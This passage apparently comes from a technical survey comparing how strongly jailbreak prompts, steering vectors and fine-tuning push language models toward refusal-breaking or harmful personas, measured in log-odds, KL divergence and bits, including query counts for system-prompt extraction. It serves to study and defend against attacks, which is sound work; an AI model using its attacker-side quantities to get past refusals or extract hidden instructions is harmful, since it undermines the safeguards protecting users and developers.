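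The shifts may also move the activations to different regions. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model's activations normally stay within a limited region, and that later layers process them less reliably when they leave it. A prompt produces activations through the model's usual computation, so it seems less likely to push them out of that region than an arbitrary vector of the same length. The steering vector could then produce garbled text where the prompt produces a fluent answer.

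Even identical shifts at one layer can lead to different replies, because the rest of the computation may differ. With a prompt attack, later layers can attend to the words of the prompt. After full fine-tuning, the later layers have new weights and can respond differently to the same activations. Steering may act on every token of the reply or only on the first. A tester could measure the shift at all layers and tokens, but would have to decide how much each one counts, and the ranking of the methods could depend on that choice.

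## Converting prompts, steering and weight changes to log-odds

Equal changes inside a model can lead to different replies, so several researchers compare interventions by their effect on the output. The most direct proposals use the log-odds of a behaviour, which are 0 when its probability is 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. Bigelow and colleagues give a formula that converts both steering and examples in the prompt to log-odds, and Xu and colleagues measure steering and weight changes on a closely related scale.

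### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

A model that reads many examples of a behaviour in its prompt becomes more likely to continue it. Bigelow and colleagues treat this as Bayesian inference between two hypotheses, that the model should show the behaviour ($c$) or that it shouldn't ($c'$). After a prompt $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\ln\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\ln\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

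The first term on the right is the prior, which measures how likely the model is to show the behaviour before it processes any examples. The second is the evidence in the examples.

If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, $N$. Language models gain less from each further example, though. In earlier work, the part of a model's error that examples can remove fell roughly as $A/n^{\alpha}$ by the $n$th example. Adding this up over $N$ examples gives

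$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}\approx\frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0$, each example would count the same. With $\alpha=0.5$, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

For steering, the derivation assumes that the behaviour corresponds to one direction in the activations, and that the log-odds rise in a straight line as the activations move along it. A steering vector of magnitude $m$ then adds a fixed amount, $am$, whatever the prompt. In effect, it changes the prior. The complete formula is

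$$\text{log-odds}=am+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the total passes 0, which happens at

$$N^*(m)=\left(-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

examples.

$N$ is the number of examples in a single prompt, as in many-shot jailbreaking. It doesn't count queries, so the formula can't convert "robust to 100 queries" to log-odds. The formula also doesn't cover a suffix found by GCG or a request rewritten by PAIR, because these contain no examples.

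### How many examples one unit of steering replaces

Suppose $a=2$, $b=-6$, $\gamma=1.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$. (These values are invented.)

| Steering magnitude $m$ | Log-odds with no examples | Probability with no examples | Examples needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | 16 |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 7.1 |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Each unit of steering adds 2 to the log-odds, but the first unit reduces the number of examples the attacker needs by about nine, the second by about five and the third by about two.

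The rate also depends on how many examples the prompt already contains. To match one more unit of steering, an attacker who starts with $N$ examples has to add

$$\left(\sqrt N+\frac{a}{\gamma}\right)^2-N$$

of them. That is about 2 examples starting from none, 12 starting from 16 and 28 starting from 100. A tester can therefore say that one unit of steering is worth 12 examples only if they also give the starting point. The constant exchange rate is between $m$ and $N^{1-\alpha}$. Here, one unit of steering is always worth $a/\gamma=1.33$ units of $\sqrt N$.

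### How well the formula predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that models normally avoid: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona has 1,000 questions asking whether a statement is something the model would say. The answer that fits the persona is "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half, so a model that always agrees scores 50%. The prompts contained up to 128 answered examples, and they read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model.

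They fitted the four parameters separately for each model and persona, using averages over 100 random sets of examples. To test the fit, they left out about three neighbouring steering magnitudes at a time and predicted the results for those. On Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossover points. The correlations were similar for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, except that Qwen's correlation for crossover points was 0.91. On Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation for probabilities was also 0.98.

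These are impressive fits for four parameters, but the test is fairly easy. It covers new steering magnitudes for a persona and model to which the formula was already fitted, so anyone studying a new behaviour has to estimate all four parameters again. Many of the measured probabilities are also close to 100%, where almost any rising curve would fit. And a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted values are accurate, since predictions that were all half the true value would have a correlation of 1. For traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87.

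The most useful part of the result is additivity, which means that an example adds the same amount to the log-odds with steering as without it. This is harder to satisfy than the check on exchange rates in the first section, which tests whether two attacks that each match a third also match each other. If "match" means having equal log-odds on the same requests, attacks pass that check automatically (apart from noise), so passing proves little.

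Two weak attacks can also look surprisingly strong together when their effects add in log-odds. With the invented parameters, four examples raise the probability from 0.25% to 4.7%, and one unit of steering raises it to 1.8%. Adding the two gains in probability would predict about 6% for the combination, but adding the log-odds gives $-6+3+2=-1$, which is 27%. A tester who looked only at success rates might conclude that the attacks amplify each other, even though each adds the same amount to the log-odds as it does alone.

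### Adding weight changes to the scale

The formula has no term for fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues partly address this by multiplying a trained weight change by $m$, as one does with a steering vector, and measuring the output at each value of $m$.

For each question $q$, they take a matched pair of answers. $A_p$ shows the target concept and $A_n$ shows its opposite. The loss of an answer is $\mathcal L=-\ln P(A\mid q)$, which a tester gets by adding up the negative log-probabilities of its tokens. Xu and colleagues then assume that the probability of each answer is a product of two factors,

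$$P(A_p\mid q)=P(u)\,P(p_p),\qquad P(A_n\mid q)=P(u)\,P(p_n).$$

$P(u)$ is the chance of a coherent answer that does the task. $P(p_p)$ and $P(p_n)$ are the preferences for the concept and its opposite, and they add up to 1. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels $P(u)$, which leaves the preference log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{P(p_p)}{P(p_n)}=\mathcal L_n-\mathcal L_p.$$

Adding the equations cancels the preferences instead, so $P(u)=e^{-\mathcal L_p}+e^{-\mathcal L_n}$. The utility log-odds are the log-odds of this sum, $\ln\frac{P(u)}{1-P(u)}$.

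An example of an attack on refusal, with invented figures, shows why a tester needs both numbers. Let $A_p$ be a compliant reply and $A_n$ a refusal, and suppose for simplicity that the only other possible output is gibberish.

| | Refusal | Compliance | Gibberish | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 5% | 5% | −2.89 | 2.94 |
| Attack A | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.11 | 2.94 |
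| Attack B | 45% | 5% | 50% | −2.20 | 0 |

Attack B raises the preference log-odds by 0.69 without making the model comply more often. The model refuses less because it produces gibberish half the time, which lowers the utility log-odds. Converting both log-odds back to probabilities and multiplying them gives the compliance rate, which for attack A is $0.526\times0.95=50\%$.

### Three regions

Xu and colleagues took these measurements on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using the psychopathy questions, open-ended questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. The preference curves for steering vectors, LoRA and local fine-tuning usually had three regions. Preference log-odds rose almost linearly near $m=0$, as the formula from Bigelow and colleagues predicts, then went through a transitional region where the trend changed, and finally flattened. Utility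 log-odds peaked near $m=0$ and fell as the intervention grew in either direction.

To describe the whole curve, they multiply the straight line by a decay factor $D(m)$, so that

$$\text{preference log-odds}=(\alpha_p m+\beta_p)\,D(m)+b_p.$$

$D(m)$ shrinks as the intervention pushes the activations out of their normal region. The curve usually fits well, with $R^2$ above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. But the curve has nine parameters, six of them in $D(m)$ (three for positive $m$ and three for negative $m$), so a good fit to a smooth set of points is not surprising.

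Using the curve to predict results on new questions is harder. When Xu and colleagues applied the parameters fitted on training questions to test questions, steering vectors had an average $R^2$ for preference between 0.53 and 0.88, depending on the model and how they built the vector. Local fine-tuning did much worse, with a lowest $R^2$ of −12.03 on AxBench with Qwen, which is far worse than always predicting the average. Fitting the same kind of curve directly to those test questions gave 0.99, so the shape was right but the parameters from training didn't fit the new questions. The AxBench test set has only eight questions per concept, which may explain some of the failure. Still, an exchange rate estimated on one set of requests may be wrong for the next, especially for weight changes, whose effect depends on the input.

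The multiplier doesn't measure training effort either, because setting $m=0.5$ applies half of a finished weight change, which isn't the same as training for half as many steps. To match steering to 500 steps of fine-tuning, a tester has to run those steps, measure the log-odds, and find the steering magnitude that gives the same value. They can measure a jailbreak prompt in the same way. If a closed model doesn't reveal token probabilities, they have to estimate the log-odds by sampling replies, which takes about 400 replies per expected success when the probability is 0.25%.

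### Problems with paired answers

The two answers cover nearly every valid reply to a yes-or-no question, but very few of the possible replies to an open-ended one. If a model gives each token of a 50-token answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-15}$, so utility log-odds would be near −35 even for a model that works perfectly well. They would also fall if an attack made the model prefer different but equally good wording.

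Xu and colleagues sometimes use the average loss per token to reduce the effect of length. This changes the scale, so a loss difference of 10 between two 50-token answers becomes 0.2. It can also make the utility formula undefined. If both answers have an average loss of $\ln 2$ per token, each contributes 0.5 to $P(u)$, so the denominator, $1-P(u)$, is 0.

The assumption that preference and utility are independent is probably least safe for fine-tuning. Training on compliant answers may teach the model their style as well as their content. If the test answers share that style, both effects raise their probability, and the scale counts the whole increase as preference. A single steering vector has less capacity to encode a style, so the comparison may overstate the strength of fine-tuning relative to steering.

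### Where the straight line ends

Steering has a steady effect only within a limited range. On Llama 3.1 8B, Bigelow and colleagues found that this range was about −3 to 3 for the harmful personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Far outside it, even a long prompt full of examples didn't keep the model's answers above chance. On phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, steering had no clear effect. The model may represent these concepts non-linearly, or the method may have produced a poor vector. Either way, a measured $a$ near zero shows only that this vector failed, not that the model resists steering.

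The choice of vector also matters in models that do respond to steering. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Gemma's accuracy on the psychopathy questions was 50% without steering, 53% with a vector computed as a difference between average activations, and 97% with a vector trained by gradient descent. No single conversion to log-odds therefore applies to all steering on this model.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why a tester should also avoid tracking the probability of a single token. They analyse a simplified language model in which steering adds $\alpha v$ to an activation $h$ just before the model turns it into token probabilities. Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, not the exponent above. As $\alpha$ grows, the probability of most tokens, including many that belong to the target concept, rises, peaks and then falls,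 but the combined probability of all the concept's tokens keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions.

The same simplified model also explains the straight line. If $w_z$ and $w_{z'}$ are the output weights for two tokens, then

$$\ln\frac{p(z)}{p(z')}=(w_z-w_{z'})^\top(h+\alpha v),$$

which is linear in the steering strength even while both probabilities rise and fall. That may be why "Yes" against "No" behaves so well. But the strength at which a token's probability peaks varies with the context, so a tester who followed only one opening word, such as "Sure", could get a different exchange rate for each request.

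Real behaviours also aren't neatly binary. *Stories in Space* (2026), which measures how strongly a model associates several concepts with a story, reports that steering towards sadness also affected anger. An attack on one kind of refusal could likewise change other kinds, and a single log-odds figure would not show that.

The formula's term for examples also has limits, because it assumes that consistent examples always raise the log-odds. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) varied the number of examples from 0 to 16 and found that, for broad targets, a few examples gave most of the gain. This is compatible with the formula, because scores level off near their maximum even if the log-odds keep rising. But for narrowly specified targets, more examples sometimes made the results worse, which the formula doesn't allow. One vector also can't always imitate a prompt. *Steer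 Like the LLM* (2026) trained steering methods to reproduce the effect of instructions and found several types of instruction that changes along a single direction apparently couldn't capture.

### When a shift in log-odds matters

The same shift in log-odds can change the success rate by a little or a lot, depending on the starting rate. Each row below shows a shift of 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

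| Log-odds | Success rate | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.25% to 1.8% | 1.6 |
| −4 to −2 | 1.8% to 11.9% | 10.1 |
| −1 to 1 | 26.9% to 73.1% | 46.2 |
| 4 to 6 | 98.2% to 99.8% | 1.6 |

Which column matters depends on the attacker. The first shift gives almost nothing to someone who gets one try. But for someone who can take 100 independent samples and recognise a good answer, it raises the chance of at least one success from 22% to 84%. The shift from −1 to 1 makes almost no difference to that second attacker, who would almost certainly have succeeded anyway.

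Log-odds are therefore better for detecting that an attack is starting to work, while success rates are better for judging what the attacker gains. A model at −6 and one at −15 would both usually show 0 successes in 100 attempts, though a moderate steering vector may be enough to make the first one fail. A tester who can read token probabilities can see the difference in log-odds.

Averaging success rates before converting them to log-odds can also understate an attack's effect. Suppose half of the requests start at log-odds of −6 and the other half at 0, and an attack adds 2 to each. The overall success rate rises from 25.1% to 44.9%, which is a shift of only 0.89 in log-odds. For a model whose requests all started at the same level, the same calculation would give 2. Testers should compute the shift for each request and then average, and publish the success rates separately. Bigelow and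 colleagues fitted their formula to average probabilities, so their values of $a$ and $\gamma$ describe the average and may understate the effect on individual prompts.

### Matching by KL divergence

Log-odds require the tester to name a behaviour first. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead measures how much an intervention changes the entire output distribution. If $P_0$ is the distribution over next tokens before the attack and $P_1$ the distribution after it,

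$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_1)=\sum_y P_0(y)\ln\frac{P_0(y)}{P_1(y)}.$$

The result is in nats (natural-logarithm units) and is 0 if nothing changes. A tester who can read the probabilities can compute it for a prompt, a steering vector or a weight change.

KL has no direction, however. Attacks A and B in the table of invented figures both have a divergence of 0.51 nats, although A makes the model comply half the time and B mostly adds gibberish. KL also weights shifts by where they start. For a behaviour with probability $p$, a small log-odds shift $\delta$ gives

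$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2,$$

so the same small shift counts about 100 times as much at 50% as at 0.25%. Even for a shift of 2, the divergence is 0.46 nats from −1 to 1 but only 0.011 from −6 to −4. The square matters too. Near the starting point, doubling a steering vector doubles the shift in log-odds but quadruples the KL divergence, so "twice as strong" has different meanings on the two scales.

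Recent studies therefore mostly use KL to hold side effects equal, and then compare the intended effect. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) scaled 960 random directions so that each changed Qwen3-14B's output on neutral prompts by 0.09 to 0.11 nats. For a small vector of magnitude $c$ and direction $v$, the divergence is about $\frac12c^2v^\top Fv$, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Two vectors of the same length can have very different values of $v^\top Fv$, so matching their lengths doesn't equalize how much they change the output. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) makes a similar correction with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, because random vectors do less damage than meaningful ones of the same length.

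Interventions with equal KL divergence had widely different effects. A steering vector against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) raised the model's score for the intended answers by 4.2, while 95% of 320 fully random directions raised it by less than 2.4. On separate data, the score shift carried over only in the Qwen model, and accuracy gains did not carry over in any tested case. A real shift in a continuous score may leave the model's final choices unchanged.

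Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used a similar KL budget on neutral text in three models. The direction that best detected whether an answer was true moved the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between average activations did. Because they set the budget separately for each model and concept, their results can rank vectors within a model but can't show which model is easier to steer. They also warn that vectors with equal KL on neutral text may not disrupt the task equally.

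A jailbreak prompt changes nothing for the next user, so its divergence on neutral prompts is zero unless the tester adds the jailbreak to those prompts too. Without that step, a fixed limit on divergence would constrain steering and fine-tuning but not prompting. Adding the jailbreak seems fairer if the aim is to compare damage to the attacker's own session.

### When the matching rule changes the result

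In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the matching rules. They copied features from one sentence into another to make Llama 3.1 8B switch between "is" and "are". A reference method of computing the change succeeded on 175 of 304 inputs. They then computed the change by a second method and scaled it to match the reference in vector length or KL.

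At equal length, the second method lost 11 of the 175 successes and gained one elsewhere. At equal KL, it agreed with the reference on all 304 inputs. A tester who matched the methods only by length would therefore have concluded that the second was weaker.

KL had an advantage, though, because the output distribution includes the probabilities of "is" and "are", which the test was measuring. When Zhang and colleagues left those two words out of the KL calculation, the second method lost two successes that it had kept under full KL. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", matching the vector's length separately at each token agreed with the reference better than KL did. That subset is small, but it shows that KL isn't always the better rule.

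Over a full reply, the divergence also depends on the reply's length and on which model's text the tester uses. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) writes the divergence of a whole reply as a sum over its tokens, averaged over text from the steered model. At 0.05 nats per token, a 20-token refusal totals 1 nat and a 400-token answer totals 20. An attack that makes the model answer at length would therefore look stronger than one that gets the same information in a paragraph. The ranking could change again if the tester used the original model's text, which is mostly refusals.

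A very large divergence may still be a useful warning that an intervention has failed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports steering tests in which every success had a KL divergence below 12. But only 7 of the 19 cases below 12 were successes, so a small divergence didn't mean that the intervention had worked.

### Equal answers that don't last equally long

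Matching two attacks on the current answer, by log-odds or by KL, doesn't show how the model will respond to the next message. Under the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, with the invented parameters, steering at $m=3$ and a prompt with 16 examples both bring the model to 50%. If the attacker then adds 16 more examples, the steered model reaches 99.8% and the prompted model 92%, because a second 16 examples add less to the log-odds than the first 16.

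Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this with coin flips in nine open models. They gave each model some information about a coin, added new flips, and measured how far its estimate moved. If $r$ is the slope of the final estimate on the share of heads in the old information, and $s$ is its slope on the share in $n$ new flips, the old information is worth

$$w=n\,\frac{r}{s}$$

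flips. For an ideal reasoner, 64 recorded flips are worth 64, whether the prompt lists them or just gives the totals. In the nine models, they were worth between 20 and 53 as a list and between 9 and 151 as totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

In the two 8B models, a steering vector could produce the same estimate as a list of flips. Sixteen new flips undid the steered estimate, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. In a 27B model with a different architecture, the steered estimate persisted. Steering won't always be this fragile, because an attacker can keep adding a vector at every token. But a tester who matches a steering vector and a jailbreak on the first reply should also continue the conversation, for example with a message reminding the model of its rules, and check whether the two still match.

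## Counting attacks in bits

Log-odds and KL divergence measure a model's output. Bits can also measure an attacker's input, whether text, a vector or a set of training examples, so they seem like a natural common scale. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of $K$ equally likely ones takes $\log_2 K$ bits, and an event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits.

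The simplest count is the size of the attack as a file:

| Attack | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Setting one of 8 billion weights to zero | $\log_2(8\cdot10^9)$, to name the weight | 33 |
| Suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | $20\times15.6$ | 312 |
| Steering vector with 4,096 entries | $4{,}096\times16$ | 65,536 |
| Rank-16 LoRA on one layer of that width | $131{,}072\times16$ | 2,097,152 |

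Saving the steering vector with 32 bits per entry would double its bit count without changing the attack, and many of the bits in any of these files may have no effect. Researchers have therefore proposed counting only the bits that have some effect, but they disagree about which effect matters.

### What fine-tuning adds to the weights

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) measures how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples. In its thought experiment, Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, using $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for an answer to which the model gives probability $p$. This number of bits is the model's loss on that example. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. As the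 model learns to predict the answers, they take fewer bits to send.

Let $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ be the loss on example $i$ before the model trains on it, and let $L_{\text{test}}$ be the finished model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length (EDL) is

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}\bigr].$$

Suppose four examples have losses of 3.0, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5 nats, and the final test loss is 0.4. The differences are 2.6, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 4.2 nats. Dividing by $\ln 2$ gives about 6.1 bits.

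Memorization doesn't add to the EDL, because the final loss is measured on new examples. If the training answers are random, the model can memorize them, but its test loss won't improve and the EDL will stay near zero.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measure memorization, which EDL leaves out. They trained models on sequences of random tokens, each containing 704 bits, and measured how many of those bits the model had stored. On a small model, LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. One LoRA adapter held about 650,000 bits of random text, none of which would add to its EDL. EDL is more relevant to an attack on refusal, since the attacker wants answers to new requests, while the number of memorized bits is more relevant to planting one particular fact.

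### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

The main use of EDL is to find out whether fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. Eliciting a hidden ability should take far less information than teaching a new one. Accuracy before training can't distinguish the two cases, because the model may score zero in both.

According to Donoway and colleagues, EDL per example also changes differently in the two cases as the training set grows. In elicitation it falls steadily, because the first few examples supply most of the useful information. In teaching it can rise at first, because a model may have to learn several parts of a task before any of them helps on new examples.

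They preview experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and a small model trained on children's stories. In the most convincing test, they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with operators. Training it on a later task that relied on the skill looked like elicitation instead of teaching, and the information required fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The test is good evidence because the researchers knew which models had the skill.

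*Bits That Count*, apparently the full study, extends the tests to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large share of the model's best performance.

A single answer can provide several bits if it is surprising enough. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, and only one of them predicts "yes" for some question. A "yes" then identifies the rule and provides 10 bits. But that happens only once in 1,024 times, and the average answer provides about 0.011 bits. Donoway and colleagues overstate this when they write that the mutual information between an answer and the rule can be large even if the answer has little entropy. Mutual information is an average, and it can't exceed the entropy of the answer.

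Another way to study elicitation is to count the trained parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits.

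Donoway and colleagues also found that LoRA fell well behind full fine-tuning once EDL passed a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation and more than 1 for teaching. The elicitation threshold is probably not a storage limit, since Tan and colleagues stored at least 2 bits per parameter in LoRA adapters. Donoway and colleagues leave the explanation open.

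EDL could also test whether the quick recovery that Che and colleagues saw after unlearning was elicitation, and whether a model trained on filtered data needs teaching. But the published EDL thresholds come from tasks that don't include refusal or unlearning, so they may not apply.

The training method doesn't settle the question either, since *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised training and reinforcement learning can each elicit capabilities or create them. Still, reinforcement learning has trouble teaching answers that the model never produces. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per sampled answer. Tan and colleagues compared supervised training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several of the model's own answers to each prompt. At equal accuracy on addition, supervised training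 stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples and GRPO about 57. When they planted secret two-digit codes in the training data, supervised training stored 92% of the codes' bits and GRPO stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code and so was rarely rewarded for one.

### Why a higher EDL isn't a stronger attack

EDL depends on how the attacker trains. In the table, three invented runs use the same four examples and reach the same test loss of 0.4 nats.

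| Run | Loss on each example before training on it | EDL |
|---|---|---|
| One example at a time | 3.0, 1.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 6.1 bits |
| Same, with a faster-learning algorithm | 3.0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 3.8 bits |
| All four examples in one batch | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 15.0 bits |

All three attackers end up with equally good models. The batch run has the highest EDL only because the model makes all four predictions before its first update. The order of the examples also affects EDL, since starting with the most informative one lowers the loss on the rest.

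Donoway and colleagues consider the dependence on the algorithm a feature, because training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information. They recommend keeping the algorithm fixed and either using the same order of examples or averaging over several orders. That works for studying what a model already knows, but less well for comparing attackers, who are free to choose different algorithms. If two attacks reach the same test loss, the one with the lower EDL is arguably stronger, because it needed less information.

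The test set also affects the result. If training saves 20 bits on each question about one dangerous procedure, but those questions make up only 1% of the test, the average saving is 0.2 bits per question. An attacker who wanted only that procedure would have succeeded despite a very low EDL.

Testers also have to choose which tokens to score. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, so that learning a format doesn't look like learning an ability. But an attack on refusal may mostly teach the model to start an answer instead of an apology. Testers could report EDL separately for the opening words and the content.

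### What each reply gives away

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, count information that travels the other way, from the model to the attacker. Let $T$ be something the attacker wants to know, such as a hidden system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and let $Z$ be everything the attacker sees in one reply. The mutual information $I(Z;T)$ is the average number of bits that a reply reveals about $T$. Kaneko and Baldwin argue that an attacker who accepts an error rate of $\varepsilon$ needs at least

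$$N\ge\frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. With a 1% error rate and 0.1 bit per query, that is $6.64/0.1$, or about 67 queries.

The experiments covered seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 4, with up to 2,000 queries per attack. The attacks tried to extract system prompts, get harmful answers, and recover articles that the model had been made to unlearn. For GCG and PAIR, which adapt to earlier results, doubling the leakage roughly halved the number of queries, as predicted. On a plot with logarithmic axes, their average slope for each model was between −1.03 and −0.97, close to the predicted −1. Simple paraphrasing, which ignores earlier replies, had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26.

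Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Also seeing logits, the scores from which the model computes each token's probability, reduced this to about a hundred, and seeing the model's full reasoning as well reduced it to a few dozen, though elsewhere the paper describes the saving from showing both as roughly tenfold. Making sampling less random reduced leakage and slowed attacks. Whatever the exact formula, a provider can therefore considerably increase the number of queries an attacker needs by hiding logits and reasoning.

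The formula itself is wrong for yes-or-no properties, which contain at most one bit. If a reply reveals the property completely, one query is enough, but the formula gives seven. Now suppose each reply has a 10% chance of revealing the property and otherwise reveals nothing, so it leaks 0.1 bit on average. After 38 queries, the probability that the attacker still hasn't learned the property is $0.9^{38}\approx1.8\%$. A guess is then wrong half the time, so the overall error rate is 0.9%, and 38 queries are enough where the formula gives 67.

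A different version in the same paper does hold. If $T$ has $K$ equally likely values,

$$N\ge\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2K-1}{I(Z;T)}.$$

For an eight-digit code at 0.1 bit per query, that is about 250 queries. The minimum of 67 is valid when $T$ has at least about 210 possible values.

Another problem is that Kaneko and Baldwin define $T$ for jailbreaks as whether the attack succeeds, but the attacker wants to make the model comply, not to find out whether it will. An attacker who is certain that the model will refuse has all the information about $T$ but still doesn't have the answer they wanted.

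Part of the inverse pattern for jailbreaks may also arise because the success rate determines both the bits in the success flag and the number of tries needed. If one reply in 1,000 succeeds, the flag contains only about 0.011 bits and the attacker needs about 1,000 tries. If one in 100 succeeds, the flag contains about 0.08 bits and the attacker needs about 100 tries. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because it should apply to paraphrasing as well.

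A more sensible $T$ for a jailbreak would be the identity of the prompt that works. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 candidate prompts works. An attacker who tries them one by one, and learns only whether each fails, needs about 500 queries on average. Identifying the right prompt takes about 10 bits of information, so if each reply could rule out half of the remaining candidates, about 10 queries would be enough. Logits can help narrow down the candidates faster because they may show that a failed prompt came close.

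Leakage is also difficult to measure. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a language model to estimate it, using methods designed to give a lower bound. They call the result conservative, but for a defender it is optimistic, because underestimating the leakage overestimates the number of queries an attack needs.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) instead defines leakage as the forbidden information an attacker gains from the exchange. This definition suits an attacker who wants to learn something, and it doesn't depend on whether any single reply counts as a jailbreak. The paper's proposed defence limits expected leakage by sometimes returning an empty reply at random.

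### Bits of control over the output

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between kinds of attack in bits. The comparison is also one of the oldest, first appearing in 2023 as *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. The published version covers models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so it is mostly of historical interest, but few studies have put tokens and activations on one scale so explicitly.

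Fort chose random strings of tokens and tried to make the model produce them exactly. He either changed the activations of the first few input tokens, just after the model had turned them into vectors, or replaced the tokens themselves. The length of the string he could force half the time grew in proportion to the number of input tokens whose activations he controlled.

The attack resistance, $\chi$, is the number of input bits needed to control one output bit. If each activation has $d$ entries of $p$ bits, the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, and controlling one token's activations determines $\kappa$ output tokens, then

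$$\chi=\frac{dp}{\kappa\log_2V}.$$

For Pythia-70M, a small open model, one token's activations contain $512\times16=8{,}192$ bits and control 24.2 output tokens, or about 378 bits, so $\chi$ is about 22. When Fort replaced tokens instead, controlling one output token took about 8.3 input tokens. Input and output tokens contain the same number of bits, so $\chi$ is also about 8.3.

Changing the activations is about 200 times as powerful per token as changing the prompt, but 2.6 times weaker per bit. The reversal comes entirely from dividing by the number of bits.

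The result per bit depends on the model using all 16 bits of every activation entry, which Fort doubts. If it effectively used 6 bits, $\chi$ for activations would be about 8, the same as for tokens, and if it used 4, activations would be more efficient than tokens. Fort also optimized activations with gradients but chose tokens greedily, one position at a time, so a better search might have found attacks that use fewer tokens.

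$\chi$ also varies between models. Fort describes it as stable, at about 15 to 25, and this held for the Pythia models, but $\chi$ was 49 for Phi-1, a model from Microsoft.

Forcing an exact random string is also much harder than a jailbreak, which can succeed with any of a huge number of compliant replies. If a model already complies 0.25% of the time, making it always comply takes $\log_2 400\approx8.6$ bits of control over the output, about half of what it takes to dictate one random token.

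### Bits of selection

An attacker can also supply those bits by generating many replies and keeping the best. Choosing one of $N$ replies supplies at most $\log_2N$ bits, which is 8.6 bits for the 392 outputs per request in the GE experiment and 13.3 bits for Best-of-N with 10,000 tries.

The limit also applies to how much selection can change the output. If the model gives a reply $y$ with probability $P(y)$, the chance that $y$ appears at all among $N$ samples is at most $N\,P(y)$. The attacker can't select a reply that doesn't appear, so the probability of ending up with $y$ is

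$$P_N(y)\le N\,P(y).$$

Choosing one of $N$ samples can therefore multiply the probability of any reply, or of success overall, by at most $N$. Each additional bit requires twice as many samples, so 10 bits take about a thousand samples and 20 bits about a million. The attacker supplies these bits by recognising a good reply, so picking at random adds none.

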